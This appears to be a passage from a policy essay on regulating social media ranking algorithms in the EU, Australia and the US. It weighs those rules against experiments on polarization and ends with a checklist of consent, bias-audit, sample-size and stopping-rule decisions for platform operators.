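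MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the July findings treated personalized recommendations as one of several addictive features, alongside infinite scrolling and autoplay. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* objects to ranking because it can create a "rabbit hole" that harms users' mental health, especially that of minors and vulnerable adults, not because of its political effects. TikTok disputes the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). Liu and colleagues measured policy opinions after a few videos, so their null results on political rabbit holes don't help the company much.

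The European Commission's latest step, announced in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), is unrelated to feeds. If the Commission confirms preliminary findings like these, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

### Australia

Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on November 25, 2026. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026), platforms will have to notify new and existing users and let them choose a default feed, either one that includes personalized recommendations or one that shows the friends and creators they follow. The choice is for people over 16. The law is milder than the switch to chronological defaults that some reports described.

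GeekRadar's *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands* (2026) points out that the government has not required the second option to be chronological. A platform could therefore still rank posts from followed accounts by engagement. The communications minister will specify later which services must offer the choice and how the controls work. The law's broader safety duties take effect after 12 months. Pearlman's *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (2026) reports that most experts would have preferred personalized feeds to be off by default. Because so many people keep default settings, that would have had a much larger effect.

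The law also requires platforms to write a risk assessment every year and report major design changes that create new harms (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*). The maximum penalty is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Opposition leader Angus Taylor called the bill "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if the opposition wins in 2028 (ABC News, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk*). The US ambassador warned that vaguely defined harms and large fines would push platforms to remove lawful speech.

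This criticism is reasonable for the general duty to prevent harm, since a company facing a fine that large may remove too much. It applies much less to letting users choose their feed, which removes no posts and gives officials no say over which ones rank higher.

### The United States

American law protects the platform's own choices most strongly. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws in Texas and Florida that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back to lower courts without a final ruling. But the majority treated a platform that selects and orders posts by its own standards as a speaker with First Amendment rights, much like a newspaper editor. It also said that a state may not change a private company's mix of political speech to make it more balanced.

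A state therefore probably can't require a feed to promote bridging content or show equal numbers of posts from both parties, though a company can adopt either policy voluntarily. The majority left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to users' behavior and apply no standards of the platform's own. So a platform that demotes partisan insults because it disapproves of them may have stronger protection than one that ranks purely by predicted clicks.

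States have used that opening mainly to protect children. A 2024 California law bars platforms from giving minors feeds based on their personal data unless a parent consents. In September 2025, a federal appeals court declined to block most of it. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, also from 2024, has a similar rule, which takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the regulations. Florida's law included a right to a chronological feed for everyone, but the Supreme Court didn't decide whether a state may require that.

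### Do the rules target what matters?

| Rule | Fit with the experiments |
|---|---|
| A feed without profiling (EU) | Poor. Chronological feeds have not measurably reduced affective polarization, and a popularity feed may be more toxic. |
| A choice of default (Australia) | Poor for existing users, perhaps better for new ones |
| Risk assessment and mitigation (EU) | Potentially good, because it can cover hostile ranking, but no finding has yet done so |
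| Access for researchers (EU) | Good, because outsiders can't run the largest and most useful trials alone |
| Limits on minors' feeds (California, New York) | Hardly any, since the main political trials studied adults |

Gauthier and colleagues found that switching X's algorithm on had more effect than switching it off, which did little, probably because people kept following the accounts it had led them to. A new user who picks the followed-accounts feed on the first day has not yet followed any such accounts. If that explanation is right, a choice at sign-up would matter more than one offered after ten years, though nobody has tested this.

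The right to leave a personalized feed is still worth having because it protects people's control over what they read, whether or not it makes them like their opponents more. But a government that wants less hostility should ask platforms to test rankings that reduce hostile content and publish the results, as the DSA's risk rules would allow. Becker similarly argues for independent access and audits that don't prescribe what the algorithm must show.

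### What an operator should write down

An operator who goes ahead should make and publish six decisions before changing any feeds. The entries below are examples for a platform that wants to reduce partisan hostility.

| Decision | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Warmth toward the other party, with warmth toward one's own party reported separately |
| Budget | At most 10% of the posts in any user's feed may move out of the first 50 |
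| Excluded topics | Posts about the company, its owners or laws that affect it |
| Consent | A plain notice, with a setting that stays where the user leaves it |
| Partisan asymmetry | Error rates and effects for each party, checked by outsiders |
| Stopping rule | Fixed limits on harm, and an end date unless the benefits justify renewal |

If the company reports the two thermometer ratings separately, it can't claim success just because people feel less warmly toward their own side. That change accounted for slightly more than half of the estimated effect in Stray and colleagues' trial. The company should also commit to not shifting people's policy opinions, and measure whether it has kept that commitment.

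The first topics to exempt from the ranking should be those that affect the company's own interests. A platform that opposed Australia's law, for example, would have an obvious motive to classify the law's supporters as divisive. Exempting all politics would be simpler, but the ranking would then miss most of the hostility it was meant to reduce. Elections are a harder case, but a company could freeze its settings for the last few weeks of a campaign so that nobody can adjust them in response to the polls.

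How much consent a platform needs should depend on what the ranking is meant to do. For a ranking that reduces insults, notice and an easy opt-out that stays in effect may be enough, since users can see the rule and judge it. A platform that wants to change users' policy views should need their explicit agreement beforehand, which few would probably give.

To check for partisan bias, an operator has to do more than count how many posts the ranking demotes from each side. If it demotes 12% of left-wing political posts and 18% of right-wing ones, the classifier may be biased, or right-wing users may have posted more insults that month. To find out, the operator could ask equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans to rate a sample of posts with the names hidden. Among posts that most raters on both sides consider acceptable, the ranking should demote similar shares from the left and right. If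 it demotes 4% of one group and 9% of the other, the classifier is wrongly demoting one side's posts more often.

Effects on readers also need to be reported separately by political group. In Stray and colleagues' trial, the overall result concealed a possible loss of news knowledge among people who were not Democrats. Detecting small shifts takes large groups. An operator would need about 39,000 people with the new ranking and 39,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift in policy opinions of 0.02 standard deviations. About 14,000 in each group would be enough if people also answered the same questions before the trial and their two sets of answers correlated at 0.8.

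The stopping rule should be stricter about claims of benefit than about signs of harm. If an operator checks for harm every month and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, twelve independent checks will produce at least one false alarm 46% of the time. That may be acceptable, because a pause does little damage. But if the operator used the same loose threshold for benefits, it could keep checking until one appeared by chance. It should instead judge the benefit once, on a date set in advance, and restore the old ranking if the result falls short.
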